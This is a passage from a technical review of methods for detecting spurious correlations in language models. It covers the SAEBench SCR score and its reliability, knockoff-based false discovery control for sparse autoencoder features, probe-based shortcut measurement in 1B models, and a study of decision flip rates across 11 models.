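SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes an automated version of SHIFT called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). It has no human judge. As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes it, the test trains a second probe on the spurious label, such as gender, and zeroes the *k* autoencoder features that contribute most to that probe. The score is

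(*A*_abl − *A*_base) / (*A*_oracle − *A*_base)

where *A*_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, *A*_abl is its accuracy after the removal, and *A*_oracle is the accuracy that a classifier without the bias would reach. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the score is 0.5, so the removal recovered half of the lost accuracy. Unlike SHIFT, this requires labels for the spurious feature.

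Researchers use the SCR score to compare ways of training autoencoders. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, force the direction that detects each feature to align with the direction that reconstructs it. This raised SCR scores on Pythia-160M at every sparsity level they tried, but on Gemma-2-2B it helped only when more than about 110 features were active at once. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports mostly equal or better scores for Pythia-160M and a Gemma model.

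Results like these may be weak evidence of which autoencoder is better. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the test five times on the same autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with different random seeds. With ten features removed, the average score was 0.174, and the scores from two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.031 to show a real difference. With 500 removed, they would have to differ by at least 0.086.

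SCR has problems besides noise. With 500 features removed, scores fell as the autoencoders trained for longer, as if training made the autoencoders worse. With ten removed, scores fell this way for two of four autoencoders. Chanin also used synthetic data, where the true features are known. When the test removed many features, autoencoders that recovered the true features better tended to score lower. He concludes that nobody should use SCR to evaluate autoencoders.

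That conclusion is about the score as a measure of autoencoder quality. It doesn't contradict the results of the SHIFT experiments, which directly measured whether a classifier stopped using gender.

### False discovery control for internal features

With tens of thousands of autoencoder features, some will match the labels by chance, as rare words do. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs to control the share of these false discoveries. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but no connection of its own with the label.

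The test used 4,096 film-review sentences from SST-2 and the 512 most active of 32,768 autoencoder features in Pythia-70M. A logistic regression receives all 512 features and their knockoffs. Each feature's score is

*W*ⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

where βⱼ is the feature's coefficient and β̃ⱼ is that of its knockoff. A feature unrelated to the label is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features with scores below −*t* therefore estimates how many of those above *t* are false discoveries. The method chooses the smallest *t* for which

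(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.10

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, since 12 would give 13/129, just over 0.10.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the features are noise or spurious. But the procedure limits false discoveries, not missed ones, so some of the 383 features it did not select may well be related to sentiment. He also suggests that features with strongly negative scores are misleading, although irrelevant features should get negative scores by chance.

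The 10% guarantee is doubtful here as well. The knockoffs follow a normal distribution, while autoencoder features are usually zero. One of the top ten features was active in only 5% of the sentences, so its knockoff can't have resembled it closely.

Even with perfect knockoffs, the method would only identify internal features that predict the label, just as the z-statistic with false discovery control identifies words that do. If "Spielberg" really predicted the label in SST-2, a feature that responded to the name could be selected as easily as one that responded to "excellent". Telling the two apart would still require a second dataset or a person's judgment.

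### Small instruction-tuned models

In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a student research workshop paper, Singh (2026) studied whether the geometry of a model's internal representations can show when a known shortcut will do harm. Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on three tasks with shortcuts. Two of the tasks used SST-2 with a planted shortcut. One had negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case, and the other had "Speaker 1:" before positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. The third task was MNLI, with its word-overlap shortcut.

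The next table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost without the shortcut, after training on data in which 99% of the examples followed it.

| Shortcut | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 51 | 39 |
| Speaker label | 30 | 15 |
| Word overlap | 15 | 11 |

Pretraining gave Llama little protection against the capitals shortcut. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 49.0%, about the same as guessing, compared with 93.2% when the training data had no shortcut.

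Singh then trained one probe to predict the label and another to detect the shortcut, and measured the cosine similarity between their directions. In theory, a shortcut does more harm if its direction is close to the label's. In Llama, the similarity was about 0.28 for capitals and 0.007 for the speaker label, and capitals also caused the larger loss of accuracy. But Llama lost twice as much accuracy to the speaker label as to word overlap, which had a higher similarity, so a low similarity doesn't guarantee that a shortcut is harmless.

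Penalizing this similarity during training reportedly raised accuracy without the shortcut in both models, for both the capitals and word-overlap shortcuts. All four gains were exactly 10.0 points, such as from 69.6% to 79.6% and from 81.3% to 91.3%. Four separate measurements are very unlikely to give identical gains, and each comes from a single random seed, so the results need replication before anyone relies on them.

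The starting figure of 69.6% is also much higher than the 49.0% for the same model and shortcut in the earlier experiment. The larger training set may explain the difference. It had 10,000 examples instead of 2,000, so about 100 lacked the shortcut instead of 20. This explanation would fit the Qwen experiments, where the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data, but Gemma's accuracy barely differed between the two runs.

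### Swapping irrelevant details in 11 models

Commercial services usually don't give access to a model's activations, but an analyst can still edit the input and compare the answers. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) did this with 11 models in *When Names Change Verdicts*. They wrote 3,000 short cases in ten fields, such as hiring, lending and medicine, each in two versions that differ in one supposedly irrelevant detail. A demographic swap changes a name or a stated identity. An authority swap changes a credential, such as the university behind a study. A framing swap rewords the same fact, for example from "95% survived" to "5% died".

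The table gives the flip rate, which is the percentage of cases in which the decision changes. Each model received about 300 cases.

| Model | Overall | Authority | Framing | Demographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
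| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.7 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

Most of these rates are hard to distinguish from noise. When Basu and Chakraborty changed only punctuation or replaced a word with a synonym, about 5% of decisions flipped. With 300 cases, the standard error around this 5% baseline is 1.3 points. Only Qwen3-32B's rate is more than two standard errors above the baseline, and one such result among 11 models could be chance. The baseline also can't apply equally to every model, since several had flip rates far below it.

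The results for finance are clearer. Across all the models, authority swaps changed 22.6% of investment recommendations and framing swaps changed 20.4%. Some of these changes may not be errors, however. In one example, the swap replaces a top analyst at JP Morgan with a retail investor's blog. The company's figures stay the same, but a reader could reasonably give more weight to the analyst's opinion.

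Basu and Chakraborty also had the model extract the facts into a fixed form, which a simple program then used to make the decision. This lowered the flip rate for seven of nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 6.0% to 1.7%), but raised it for GPT-5.2 (from 3.7% to 6.2%), probably because that model extracted the facts inconsistently.

These tests included Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from early 2026, but the researchers chose the suspect features in advance rather than using variation to find them. None of the studies in this section tested a variation-based detector on a 2026 frontier model. The retention analysis covered only Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, and it needs access to activations. Among the methods described earlier, UNMASK searched preference data without testing a reward model, and SART's experiments used a very small model. A detector that needs only outputs,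 such as the Normalised Sensitivity Ratio, could in principle run on a closed model, with fields such as finance and criminal justice as the contexts.
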